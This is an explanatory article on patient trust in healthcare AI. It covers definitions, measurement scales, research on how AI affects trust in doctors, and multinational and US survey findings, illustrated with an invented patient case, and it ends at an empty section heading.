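# Patient trust in healthcare AI and its effects on adoption and quality of care

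## What does it mean for a patient to trust AI?

Patient trust in healthcare AI is a patient's willingness to depend on AI, and on the people and organisations that use it, when the patient's own health is at stake. As medical AI spread, research on the subject brought together two older lines of work, one on patients' trust in their doctors and the other on operators' trust in automated machines. According to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use by September 2024, and some medical AI falls outside the agency's authority.

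Patients encounter AI in varied ways, as the invented case of Ruth, a 61-year-old with type 2 diabetes, shows. At her check-up, an ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A technician then photographs the back of Ruth's eyes, since diabetes can damage the retina. In some clinics, AI only highlights features of the image for the doctor. In others, it also suggests a diagnosis, which the doctor reviews. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptive and diagnostic support. Where no eye specialist is at hand, the clinic may use autonomous AI, which issues a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the case. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026)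 notes that the FDA has cleared one such tool for diabetic eye disease. Two days later, Ruth receives a message about her results through the patient portal, the clinic's website for records and correspondence. AI drafted the message and a nurse edited it. At home that evening, Ruth asks a chatbot whether she should worry, and only she checks its answer.

Ruth may notice only the chatbot. The note and the message look like any others, and she hears about the image analysis from her doctor. Sagona and colleagues point out that patients often have no direct contact with the AI in their care and may never learn that an algorithm influenced a diagnosis. Ruth is exposed to the errors of all four systems, but she can trust or distrust only the ones she knows about. Where the AI is hidden, whatever trust she has goes to the doctor or the clinic. With the chatbot, she has no professional to rely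 on, and her trust grows or shrinks with the answers she gets.

### Vulnerability and expectation

The most common definition of trust, cited by 28 of the 42 publications reviewed in *Trust in Group Decisions*, is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone else does, in the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not anyone can monitor it. LaRosa and Danks (2018), in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, apply much the same idea to medicine. A patient's expectations may rest on past behaviour (behavioural trust) or on beliefs about why someone acts (understanding trust). Vulnerability matters as much as expectation. A patient who skips the eye specialist because the software found nothing could lose some of her sight if the software is wrong. If the specialist has already examined her, she has little left to lose and little need to trust the software.

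Trust is also specific to a task. Philosophers usually treat it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Ruth might trust the chatbot to explain what retinopathy is but not to decide whether she can wait a month. A survey question about trusting "AI in healthcare" doesn't specify the task, so each respondent has to assume one.

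Trust is a patient's attitude. It gets confused with trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing the patient trusts. *Trust in the Healthcare System and Physicians in Croatia* points out that patients can trust physicians and institutions that do not deserve it and withhold trust from those that do. More trust is therefore not in itself an improvement, and Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, warn that trust can be excessive or blind. The useful aim is calibrated trust, which is high where a system is right and low where it is wrong.

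Reliance means acting on a system's output, with or without trusting it. Ruth may follow the software's verdict because the nearest specialist is three hours away. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by how people react to failure, since someone can feel betrayed by a friend they trusted but only disappointed by an alarm clock they merely relied on. Some conclude from this that nobody can trust a medical algorithm. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view that trust requires a trustee with a will and the capacity for goodwill, so people can only rely on ordinary machinery. Alonso and colleagues take the objection seriously but think that an altered form of trust is still possible when one side has no intentions. They prefer the term "AI-mediated trust" because AI also changes how patients trust doctors and hospitals.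 Empirical researchers mostly use "trust" in a wider sense, in which Ruth can trust the retinal software without believing that it wishes her well, provided she makes herself vulnerable to its errors and expects it to get her case right.

Acceptance means agreeing to the use of AI or saying one is ready to use it. It can exist without trust, as in Ruth's case with the distant specialist. Patients can also trust AI without wanting to use it. *When trust does not translate into service preference* (2026) describes this pattern at a large public hospital in eastern China, where patients' trust in services running on the DeepSeek language model did not lead to a preference for them. The study covers one hospital at one point in time, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is. Trust also differs from satisfaction. *Acceptance of selective contracting*, a paper on Dutch health insurance,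 distinguishes satisfaction with care already received from trust in care still to come.

*Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care* describes a model in which these ideas form a chain: a belief that a clinician or institution is trustworthy leads to an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention to be vulnerable, and the intention leads to an act. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, so Ruth may think the software is excellent and still insist on the specialist.

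### The tool, the doctor and the company

A patient can trust the software, the clinician who uses it, or the hospital or company behind it. Trust in one often rises or falls with trust in the others. Patients already trust doctors to use MRI scanners competently without knowing how the scanners work. Sagona and colleagues see this kind of trust as harder with AI, because training data and design choices can bias its output in ways the doctor may not detect.

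Patients' trust in an AI tool can also differ from their trust in whoever holds their data. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish interview study on AI in mammography. Women in the study would share their data for research or to save lives but were reluctant to let private companies have it. Their objection concerned who would hold the images, not whether software could find a tumour in them.

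A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealthcare shows a sharper split in trust. Families of two elderly patients who died allege that the company used an AI tool with a 90% error rate to deny necessary care, and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. A patient in that position could trust the doctor who recommended the care but distrust the insurer and its software. Ruth, by contrast, might believe that the retinal software is accurate, doubt that her hurried doctor looks at its reports, and refuse to let the vendor keep her photographs. If a pollster asked her whether she trusts AI in healthcare, she could not accurately answer with a simple yes or no.

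### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question with a rating scale, but small changes in wording change the result. In the survey reported in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 48.5% of more than 13,000 patients were confident that AI would improve health care, while 41.8% trusted it to give accurate information about their response to therapy.

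Longer scales depend less on any single statement. One physician trust scale, used in *How patient-physician encounters in critical medical situations affect trust*, has ten statements that patients rate from 1 to 5, for a total score between 10 and 50. A separate scale measures trust in the medical profession as a whole. In *Measuring trust in one's physician*, Weber (2024) identified six well-tested instruments for measuring trust in doctors. Together they cover ten dimensions, including technical competence, honesty and confidentiality. Even in this older field, 49 of the 225 articles that Weber screened used a home-made measure with little or no testing.

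Researchers often measure trust in machines with the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and found it valid for a range of AI applications. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) object in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* that most such scales measure how trustworthy a system seems but not whether the person is prepared to act on its advice. Their own scale has ten statements, including "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice."

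They then tested whether scores on the scale predicted people's choices. Each of 385 people in the UK read a description of symptoms, chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care, read AI advice, and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched. The correlation for the older automation scale was 0.24, but the margins of error overlap, so the new scale may not be a better predictor. The symptoms were also imaginary, and the relation might be stronger or weaker with real ones.

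Schaffernak and colleagues ran a vignette experiment in which 489 people in Germany imagined four eye consultations. The researchers randomly assigned whether the doctor used no AI, descriptive support or diagnostic support, so that differences in the answers could be attributed to the AI. Mean trust in the medical decisions was 5.37 out of 7 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Willingness to follow the advice fell from 5.62 to 5.42, but that difference could be due to chance. Trust therefore fell measurably without a clear fall in intended compliance. The participants were part-time students with jobs, not patients in a real consultation.

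In a conjoint experiment, Bracic and colleagues showed 3,000 US adults six pairs each of imaginary clinic visits for a rash, all using AI. The visits varied at random in six features, such as FDA approval and whether a clinician was present. For each pair, respondents picked the visit they preferred and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, which gave 36,000 judged visits. The analysis yields an average marginal component effect for each feature, which is how much the feature changes the chance that people choose a visit, averaged over all the other features. The method forces people to make trade-offs that they can avoid on a rating scale, but it records a preference even when they would have refused both visits.

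The remaining source of evidence is behaviour, such as whether patients refuse the scribe, follow the chatbot's advice or ask for a human, but this evidence is scarcer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, mostly of clinicians. Of these, 57 explicitly measured trust. Self-report was used in 41 of them and observed behaviour in 17, while 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness (some used more than one method). Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because people without a good alternative will act as though they trust the AI. Ruth is three hours from a specialist, so her compliance may reflect her lack of options as much as her attitude to the AI.

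### Reading a difference

Suppose 100 patients rate their trust in an AI tool at an average of 3.4 on a 5-point scale, and the average rises to 3.6 after a doctor explains the tool. The gain of 0.2 could mean that 20 patients moved up one point and the other 80 did not change, or that five patients went from 1 to 5. The average alone does not show whether trust rose slightly in a larger group or sharply in a few patients.

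Bracic and colleagues write that a clinician's presence in the rash experiment made respondents "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit, but the effect of 0.184 is a difference of 18.4 percentage points. Respondents always chose one of two visits, and about half of the visits had a clinician, so the figure implies that they picked roughly 59% of visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. That is a relative increase of about 45%. An increase of 18.4% would raise 41% to only 48%.

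Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. In the UK study, answers to the statement "I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice" averaged 3.55, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If a clearer version of the advice raised the average to 3.75, d would be 0.20 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.22. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that the average person given the clearer version reported more trust than about 59% of those given the original. If answers were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gain would give a d of 0.4.

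### Forty studies without a shared definition

Cohen's d puts results from 5-point and 7-point scales in the same units, but the scales often still measure different things. Mertz and colleagues searched three medical databases in March 2024 and included 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 of the 40 defined trust (37.5%, though they report 35%), and each defined it differently. Ten defined trust in technology, three took a general psychological approach, and two wrote about trust within healthcare.

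Some definitions of trust differ only in wording, but other differences change what a result means. One study treated willingness to accept a computer's recommendation as a visible sign of trust. Another defined trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and a third defined it as a psychological mechanism that drives clinicians to adopt a tool. Researchers who define trust as whatever drives adoption cannot test whether trust drives adoption.

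The review was deliberately quick, and many of its 40 studies concern endoscopists, midwives or laboratory staff, so it cannot show how patients in particular understand the word "trust". The inconsistency extends beyond those studies, though. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, read 82 publications on health professionals and AI and found trust treated variously as a result of a system's properties, a belief or attitude, and a product of relations between people and institutions.

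Conflicting findings are hard to interpret when studies don't define trust. Mertz and colleagues report that many studies found explanations of an AI's output important to users' trust, while two found no such benefit. Explanations may help only in some settings, or the studies may have measured different things and called them all trust. Similarly, if one survey puts patients' trust in AI at 44% and another, three years later, puts it at 60%, patients may have changed their minds, or the second pollster may have asked about an easier task. Comparisons within a single study are safer because everyone answers the same question about the same tool.

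## How can AI change a patient's trust in the doctor?

Most of the AI in Ruth's care reaches her through her doctor, so it may change what she thinks of the doctor even if she has no opinion about the software. LaRosa and Danks discussed this possibility in 2018, when most research on healthcare technology was about how people interact with machines. They report no data, but describe where patients' trust in doctors comes from and how AI could disturb it. They leave the size and even the direction of the effect for others to measure.

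### Why patients trust doctors

Behavioural trust, such as a driver's trust that the car will start, gives no guidance in a really new situation, because the driver knows what the car has done but not why. Trust based on understanding carries over to new situations, because someone who knows what a close friend values can guess how the friend will act in a crisis neither has faced before, even if the friend is hard to predict day to day.

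LaRosa and Danks argue that patients' trust in doctors is understanding trust, which rests on beliefs about the doctor's skills, values and intentions, because patients usually cannot predict what a doctor will do. For example, a patient may not know whether a high blood sugar reading calls for a new drug, another test or nothing at all.

On a first visit, a patient bases her beliefs about the doctor's knowledge and values on the doctor's role. Not every role supports such beliefs; people trust a refuse collector to come on Wednesday without learning anything about the collector's values. Society defines a doctor's role by medical knowledge and a commitment to the patient's health, so the patient already has considerable trust in a doctor she has never met.

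Under the older paternalistic model of medicine, patients assumed that the doctor knew best and would put their health above their other wishes. From the late 1980s, partly under the pressure of the AIDS epidemic, Western medicine moved towards an active patient who shares in decisions. Doctors now have to ask what a patient wants, and a doctor who fails to learn the patient's values may lose the patient's trust. A doctor can also lose trust by giving sound medical advice. LaRosa and Danks give the example of people who take lithium for bipolar disorder and need weekly blood tests because the drug can build up to harmful levels. Many find the tests a burden, and a doctor who insists on them may seem to have the wrong priorities.

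### Three routes to trust

Patients trust doctors partly because doctors are licensed. A licence shows that a public body has checked the doctor against standards that outsiders can read and criticise. It does not cover software. If software reads a patient's retina, the doctor's licence gives the patient no reason to trust that reading, and the patient needs to know whether anyone has approved the software for the job. Approval is fairly simple for some jobs. A machine that stitches cuts can pass an ordinary performance test, and the doctor decides when to use it. A system that picks the treatment that best balances a patient's interests is harder to approve, because it has to judge each situation itself and nobody can list all the situations in advance. LaRosa and Danks want regulators to test such systems in stages, like new drugs.

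Trust also comes from the doctor's social role, meaning what people in general expect doctors to know and do. AI affects this source of trust if it changes those expectations.

The last way AI can change trust in the doctor is through the patient's own experience. Patients gradually come to trust a doctor who listens to them over repeated visits, and they lose that trust if the doctor keeps ignoring their wishes. Accurate software should improve patients' experiences by reducing wrong diagnoses and unsuitable prescriptions. Software that raises many false alarms should worsen them, especially if the doctor lets the software decide.

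LaRosa and Danks work through two examples in which AI affects trust by several routes at once. In the first, a diagnostic system catches diseases that the doctor would have missed. Ruth gets treatment earlier, so she has more reason to be pleased with her care. But she also learns that the software found the disease, and if the doctor merely passes on its diagnoses, she has less reason to regard the doctor as the expert. LaRosa and Danks say that whether trust rises or falls overall is an empirical question. The gain may be harder to notice than the loss, since Ruth can see the doctor reading from a screen but can't see the misdiagnosis she avoided.

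The second example is a system that monitors patients and selects what to show the doctor. People will often tell a computer things they would hide from a person, such as having stopped taking their medicine. If Ruth admits this to the system, her doctor can skip a round of costly tests and treat the actual problem. But doctors used to learn such things by asking. A patient who thinks her doctor has handed that work to a machine can no longer assume that the doctor knows how she has been living, which was part of what patients could expect of a doctor. The system also affects licensing, because it selects which information is "appropriate" to pass on. Either the doctor must be competent to judge that selection, or a regulator must evaluate how the system makes it.

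### Intelligent users and button-pushers

How AI changes a patient's trust in the doctor depends largely on what the patient thinks the doctor adds. Suppose the retinal software recommends a referral. One doctor might read the recommendation aloud, while another looks at the photograph, explains that the software has probably reacted to a smudge on the lens, and takes the picture again. On LaRosa and Danks's account, patients who see doctors as intelligent users of AI would credit them with more expertise than before, while patients who see them as "mere button-pushers" would no longer take the role as a sign of special knowledge. Perception matters as well as competence, because a doctor who checks every image carefully but says nothing may look the same to Ruth as one who never checks.

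LaRosa and Danks do not say how much an intelligent user has to know. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports an argument that doctors do not need to fully understand how a system works, since they long prescribed aspirin without knowing how it relieved pain. If so, a doctor might qualify as an intelligent user by knowing when the software tends to fail.

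Three proposals follow from the argument:

- Doctors who use AI should have training that an independent outside body oversees, measures and approves. This keeps the role from sliding towards button-pushing, and it gives patients a reason to believe that a doctor's credentials cover the use of AI.
- Nobody should use AI in a patient's care without "educated consent" from the patient or caregiver. Informed consent requires only that the patient receive the relevant information, whereas educated consent requires a conversation in which the patient comes to understand what the system can and cannot do. A patient who discovers the AI afterwards may feel betrayed, and may stop seeing the doctor as a trusted adviser.
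- Until an AI system becomes the standard of care, the doctor must offer a human who can do the same task. A patient with no alternative can only agree on blind faith, which brings back the paternalism that active patients had left behind.

LaRosa and Danks concede that educated consent would be a heavy burden, because the technology is hard to understand. The third proposal, the right to a human, ends when the AI becomes standard care, so patients who still distrust the system then lose the choice the rule was meant to give them.

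### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

LaRosa and Danks use the word "trust" for both cars and doctors. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) agrees with philosophers who hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, and bases a warning about doctors on this view.

Hatherley argues that AI has no motives and so no goodwill. It also cannot bear an obligation, and on some accounts trusting people means believing that they ought to do something, as well as predicting that they will. If software misses a fatal disease, people cannot sensibly blame it, so they look to the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital for responsibility.

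Hatherley expects AI to become more than a tool like the stethoscope. If it comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, as they should to any better-informed source. Patients would then depend on something they can rely on but cannot trust, and relationships in the clinic would become shallower. If AI remained a tool, its effect on trust would be small, because patients would go on trusting the doctor who interprets it.

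Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections. First, some philosophers have accounts of trust that apply to artificial agents too. On one of these, an agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Second, even if those accounts fail, patients mostly need accuracy and consistency from an algorithm, so it makes little sense to complain that it is untrustworthy. Third, trust does not by itself create moral obligations. Mainz imagines a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving transfusion and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that it was possible. It seems doubtful that his trust gives the doctor a moral duty to stay silent.

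The last objection weakens Hatherley's argument only slightly, because Hatherley had already allowed for exceptions and doctors owe their patients competent care whether or not the patients trust them. The point about accuracy is harder to answer. A patient with a treatable cancer has good reason to prefer more accurate detection to a warmer relationship with her doctor, if she has to choose.

A middle position defines trust without reference to motives. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, treat trust in medical AI as a readiness to give a system discretion over a medical task after assessing it. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the views of international experts, gives a similar minimal definition. On this view, Ruth gives her doctor discretion over her care, and the doctor gives the software discretion over one part of it. Starke and Ienca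 add that the reasons for trust matter as well as the result. A patient is merely lucky if she trusts an excellent doctor only because he is a distant friend of her sister-in-law, or an excellent system only because it is convenient. Patients who cannot assess the evidence themselves can rely on the doctor's medical licence and the software's regulatory approval.

The dispute affects LaRosa and Danks's account less than the difference in terms suggests. They already say that behavioural trust is the kind suited to machines, and this is close to what Hatherley calls reliance. They also think understanding trust in an artefact is possible, though uncommon, which Hatherley would reject where the understanding concerns motives. The dispute matters more for the trust that a doctor loses. If Hatherley is right, that trust cannot move to the software, so Ruth may get a better diagnosis but has still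 lost something that accuracy does not replace. Mainz would accept that loss for enough accuracy. But a patient who thinks less of her doctor may also tell the doctor less and follow less of the advice, and even excellent software would not make up for that.

### The same doctor with and without software

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how AI support affects trust in the doctor. In April 2019 the researchers invited all 860 members of the patient panel at the University Medical Center Utrecht, and 398 took part. Some imagined being the parents of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. Within each case, participants were randomly assigned to read about a doctor who recommended treatment either with or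 without the support of AI software. They then rated the doctor from 1 to 7 on competence, integrity and benevolence, which come close to the skills, values and intentions in LaRosa and Danks's argument.

In the arthritis case, the median rating was 6.0 on every dimension, with or without the software. In the sepsis case, the doctor with software had lower median ratings for competence (5.6, against 5.8 without software) and integrity (6.0 against 6.3), and the same median for benevolence. None of these differences was statistically significant.

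The results were different when the researchers analyzed women and men separately. In the sepsis case, women rated the doctor with software lower than the doctor alone, with medians of 5.4 versus 6.0 for competence and 5.8 versus 6.5 for integrity. Men rated the doctor with software higher for competence, at 5.9 versus 5.0, though chance could explain that difference. Zondag and colleagues conclude that AI may harm the relationship, especially among women and when the stakes are high.

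The finding about women is based on ratings from 94 women. The team also examined five participant characteristics across three dimensions of trust and two cases, which makes 30 possible interactions. One or two of these would be expected to appear "significant" by chance alone, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is safer to conclude that the software made little measurable difference to patients' trust in a doctor they already rated highly.

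Some Utrecht doctors had expected a worse result. Before the study, they told the researchers that using such software could make them look dependent on it, which is the same button-pusher worry. The experiment could not test this worry because it did not vary whether the doctor used the software thoughtfully or passively. The data also predate the public's experience with ChatGPT and most of the experiments on doctors who mention using AI.

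### Trust that passes from the doctor to the tool

In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 Norwegian patients with a real diagnosis, men aged 59 to 79 whose doctors had used an AI tool to help read their prostate scans. When asked about AI, the men tended to talk about people. One described a hernia operation, a new knee joint and shoulder treatment at three different hospitals, then said the staff at his present hospital seemed skilful too. Another said that trust in the technology "comes down to trust in the person". He felt no need to question experts who had experience with the tool, as long as they could explain it to a layman.

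Experience and role both affect trust here, much as LaRosa and Danks describe, but the influence runs in the opposite direction from the one they worried about. The men's trust in doctors made the AI acceptable to them, but not as a replacement for the doctor. One said he would treat a diagnosis from AI alone as a suggestion.

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer in Liège, Belgium, and interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors about a hypothetical AI tool. Patients differed on whether they needed to know that their doctor had used AI. One said he does not ask a plumber which tools he uses. Another wanted to know, because he would then understand that the AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

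Patients in both countries wanted a human to be accountable for mistakes. A Norwegian participant said that if the machine erred, there would be nobody to blame. Others said they would forgive a doctor's error more readily than a machine's, since everyone makes mistakes. This is close to Hatherley's point about blame. The Liège doctors accepted that they would remain responsible, but they do not control how the software works. One radiologist said that if doctors must still supervise everything and carry the responsibility, the software is not worth the money. Another doubted that young radiologists who train with such software know as much as colleagues who learned without it. If that is right, a licence may guarantee less than patients assume, which strengthens the case for LaRosa and Danks's first proposal.

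Patients also feared losing contact with the doctor. In the Liège survey, 36 of the 51 men agreed that AI can improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer, but only 23 wanted it used in their own diagnosis. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, the most common serious concerns were losing the human connection, which 52% rated as high, and accountability, at 48%. *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a Polish survey, also found that patients' main concern was the lack of direct contact with the physician. Neither survey measured whether patients actually saw less of their doctors.

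LaRosa and Danks worry about doctors who defer to AI too much, but some patients also worry about doctors who defer too little. One Norwegian said his trust in the whole health system would suffer if a doctor overruled the software, declared him healthy and turned out a year later to have missed a cancer. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran written online discussions with 42 US patients in late 2022, using invented cases such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. Most would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with the AI, and some would think more of one who did, as long as the reasons made sense. Others would want reassurance or a second opinion. Much of the difference may be because the Norwegian imagined a case where the doctor was wrong, while the US patients did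 not know the outcome.

Most of the Americans also said that a doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion of the doctor. Some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology, which again fits the idea of the doctor as an intelligent user. One participant said that years of personal contact mattered more than any tool.

These groups were in some ways the easiest to reassure. Of the 42 Americans, 34 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all came from a registry of research volunteers. The Norwegians had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis, all had low-risk cancer, and several had little idea of what the AI did. In Liège, 90% of those surveyed rated their past care as good or very good. If trust in doctors extends to their tools, distrust presumably does too, but these studies included few people who distrusted their doctors.

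### Closer to the doctor, less trusting of AI

Alharbi, Aljabri and Ali (2026), in *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making Among Adults*, found that patients who reported a better relationship with their doctor trusted AI less. They surveyed visitors to four primary care centres in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in late 2025 and analysed 543 responses, from about a tenth of all adult visitors in the period.

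The team then used a mediation analysis to split the association between relationship score and trust in AI into a part that runs through satisfaction with care and a part that does not. Patients who scored a point higher on the relationship scale than otherwise similar patients tended to be more satisfied, and the part that runs through satisfaction was associated with 0.138 points more trust in AI. The rest of the association was negative, at 0.313 points less trust, so overall the patients with the closer relationship scored 0.175 points lower on trust in AI.

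The association is weak. A patient whose relationship score was one standard deviation above average would trust AI only about 0.14 standard deviations less. Age made a much larger difference, with people over 65 scoring 1.54 points below those aged 18 to 25. The evidence for the role of satisfaction is also weaker than it looks, because satisfaction had almost no correlation with trust in AI until the researchers adjusted for the doctor relationship and other factors.

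Alharbi and colleagues suggest that people who are close to their doctor rely on the doctor's judgement and feel less need for AI. Equally, people who dislike AI may put more effort into the relationship, or patients let down by their doctors may turn to AI with higher hopes. A survey that questions everyone only once cannot show whether the relationship or the attitude to AI came first. The mediation analysis cannot show this either, because the researchers had to choose the order of the variables.

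The Saudi and Norwegian results may not conflict. The Norwegian men talked about a tool used by their own doctors, while the Riyadh survey asked about AI in health decisions generally, which respondents could easily have taken to mean a rival to the doctor. Ruth's trust in her doctor could lead her both to trust the retinal software, which the doctor vouches for, and to see little point in asking the chatbot. To find out whether AI changes what she thinks of her doctor, researchers would have to measure her trust in the doctor before and after the clinic introduces the software, and compare her with patients at a clinic that did not introduce it.

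## How much do patients trust AI in their care today?

Fewer than half of hospital patients say they trust AI a lot, but even fewer say they distrust it. In the largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, staff at 74 hospitals in 43 countries offered patients a questionnaire between February and November 2023. About 13,500 patients answered each question on trust. When asked how much they trust an AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis, 43.6% answered "much" or "very much". The same level of confidence that AI can improve health care was reported by 48.5%, and 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them.

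Most of the other 56% on the diagnosis question chose "medium" (37.7% of all respondents), and the rest chose "little" or "very little" (18.6%). It would be accurate to say either that most patients lack much trust in AI diagnosis or that four in five have at least a medium amount.

Some questions had no neutral answer. One gave patients four options for whether they would prefer to visit facilities that use AI, and 71.4% preferred facilities with AI. The researchers suggest that patients may see AI as a sign of a modern hospital. The result may also include undecided patients who had to pick a side. A similar question, about facilities that use AI to aid diagnosis, did have a neutral answer, and 62.0% of patients were positive and 28.4% neutral.

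Trust in AI for diagnosis ranged from 37% in Australia to 49% in Asia and North America, with Europe at 39%. The respondents were patients who chose to fill in a form at a participating hospital, often in a radiology department, so the figures can't be used to rank continents. The data are also three years old, and 72% of the patients said they knew little or nothing about AI.

### AI in general, a chatbot or the doctor's software

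Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, showed how much patients' trust in AI depends on who uses it. In April and May 2025, they gave 1,939 US adults two scenarios in random order. Both start with a blood test that shows a risk of type 2 diabetes. In one, the doctor's AI tool drafts a diet and medication plan, which the doctor reviews and updates. In the other, the doctor tells the patient about a chatbot that reads her glucose data and health record, recommends diet and exercise, and answers basic questions.

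After each scenario, people rated how true the statement "I am comfortable with AI being used in this way" was for them. For the doctor's tool, 47.4% said it was fairly or very true, compared with 38.7% for the chatbot. The same people answered both questions, so differences in sample or date cannot explain the gap. However, the scenarios differ in task as well as user. The doctor's tool recommends medication, which is arguably riskier, so the gap might be wider if both tools did the same task.

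Surveys that ask people to compare AI with a doctor find a clear preference for the doctor. *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens* (Wewetzer, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2023 survey about AI screening in general practice, with diabetic eye disease as the main example. Of the 5,000 randomly selected adults in northern Germany who were contacted, 1,790 replied. On a six-point scale, trust in diagnoses averaged 3.53 for AI and 1.96 for physicians. Lower scores presumably mean more trust, because the paper concludes that people trusted physicians more, even though it labels 1 as "very small" trust. The paper also states that trust in doctors was about six times greater, which does not follow from these averages. The gap of 1.57 points is still large, at more than one standard deviation of the answers about AI.

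How pollsters group answers also affects the headline figure. BenefitsPRO's *45% of insured adults now trust AI as much as their physician* (2026) reports on a survey of privately insured Americans aged 21 to 64. The 45% combines the 13% who trust AI tools more than their provider with the 32% who trust both equally. The same answers would support the headline that 87% trust their provider at least as much as AI.

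*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from a San Francisco safety-net health system, which serves vulnerable populations. About 64% of respondents would trust AI recommendations given to their doctor, for example to detect sepsis early or adjust diabetes medication. But only 313 patients responded, about 5% of those contacted. White patients made up 49% of respondents but 22% of the system's patients, and giving more weight to under-represented groups reduced the White share only to 40%. Weighting also cannot correct for interest in technology, and people who dislike computers were probably less likely to complete an electronic survey about AI. The 64% is therefore weak evidence about the system's patients as a whole.

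People who already use AI tools think better of them. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) reports a market-research poll in which 44% of Americans trusted AI in healthcare. Among the 14% who used it, 88% did, which implies about 37% among everyone else. Users may still trust a tool for one purpose and not another. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 46% of Americans who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot for health reasons found the information extremely or very helpful, but only 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

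### The hospital, the insurer and the overseer

Patients may also doubt the organisation that uses the AI. For *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023. They found that 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Respondents first watched Nong and Platt's 90-second video explaining AI in healthcare, so they had a better idea of the subject than people in most polls.

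"Low trust" here covers the bottom two answers on a four-point scale. When the same research group asked people to rate the statement about responsible use again in 2025, the second-lowest answer was "somewhat true". Some of the 65.8% may therefore have had partial trust, much like the hospital patients who answered "medium".

In January 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and developers, published a national survey by the research organisation NORC. The survey sampled 1,456 patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. AI makes 51% of respondents trust healthcare less and 12% trust it more (CHAI, 2026), by their own account. Respondents did not overwhelmingly trust any single institution to oversee health AI, and favoured a mix of independent nonprofit organisations, health systems and federal regulators. They trusted insurers'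 uses of AI much less than other uses, and only around 28% trusted them even when a clinician reviewed the output.

More than 80% said that clear accountability measures would raise their trust. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to agree and few people would say that accountability makes them trust less. The coalition also produces guidance on AI governance, so it has an interest in the finding.

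Many people answer questions about their trust in healthcare AI without knowing whether it has been used in their own care. In Pew's survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. In the same survey, 53% felt they had little or no say over its use, and 63% wanted more say (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

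### Is trust falling?

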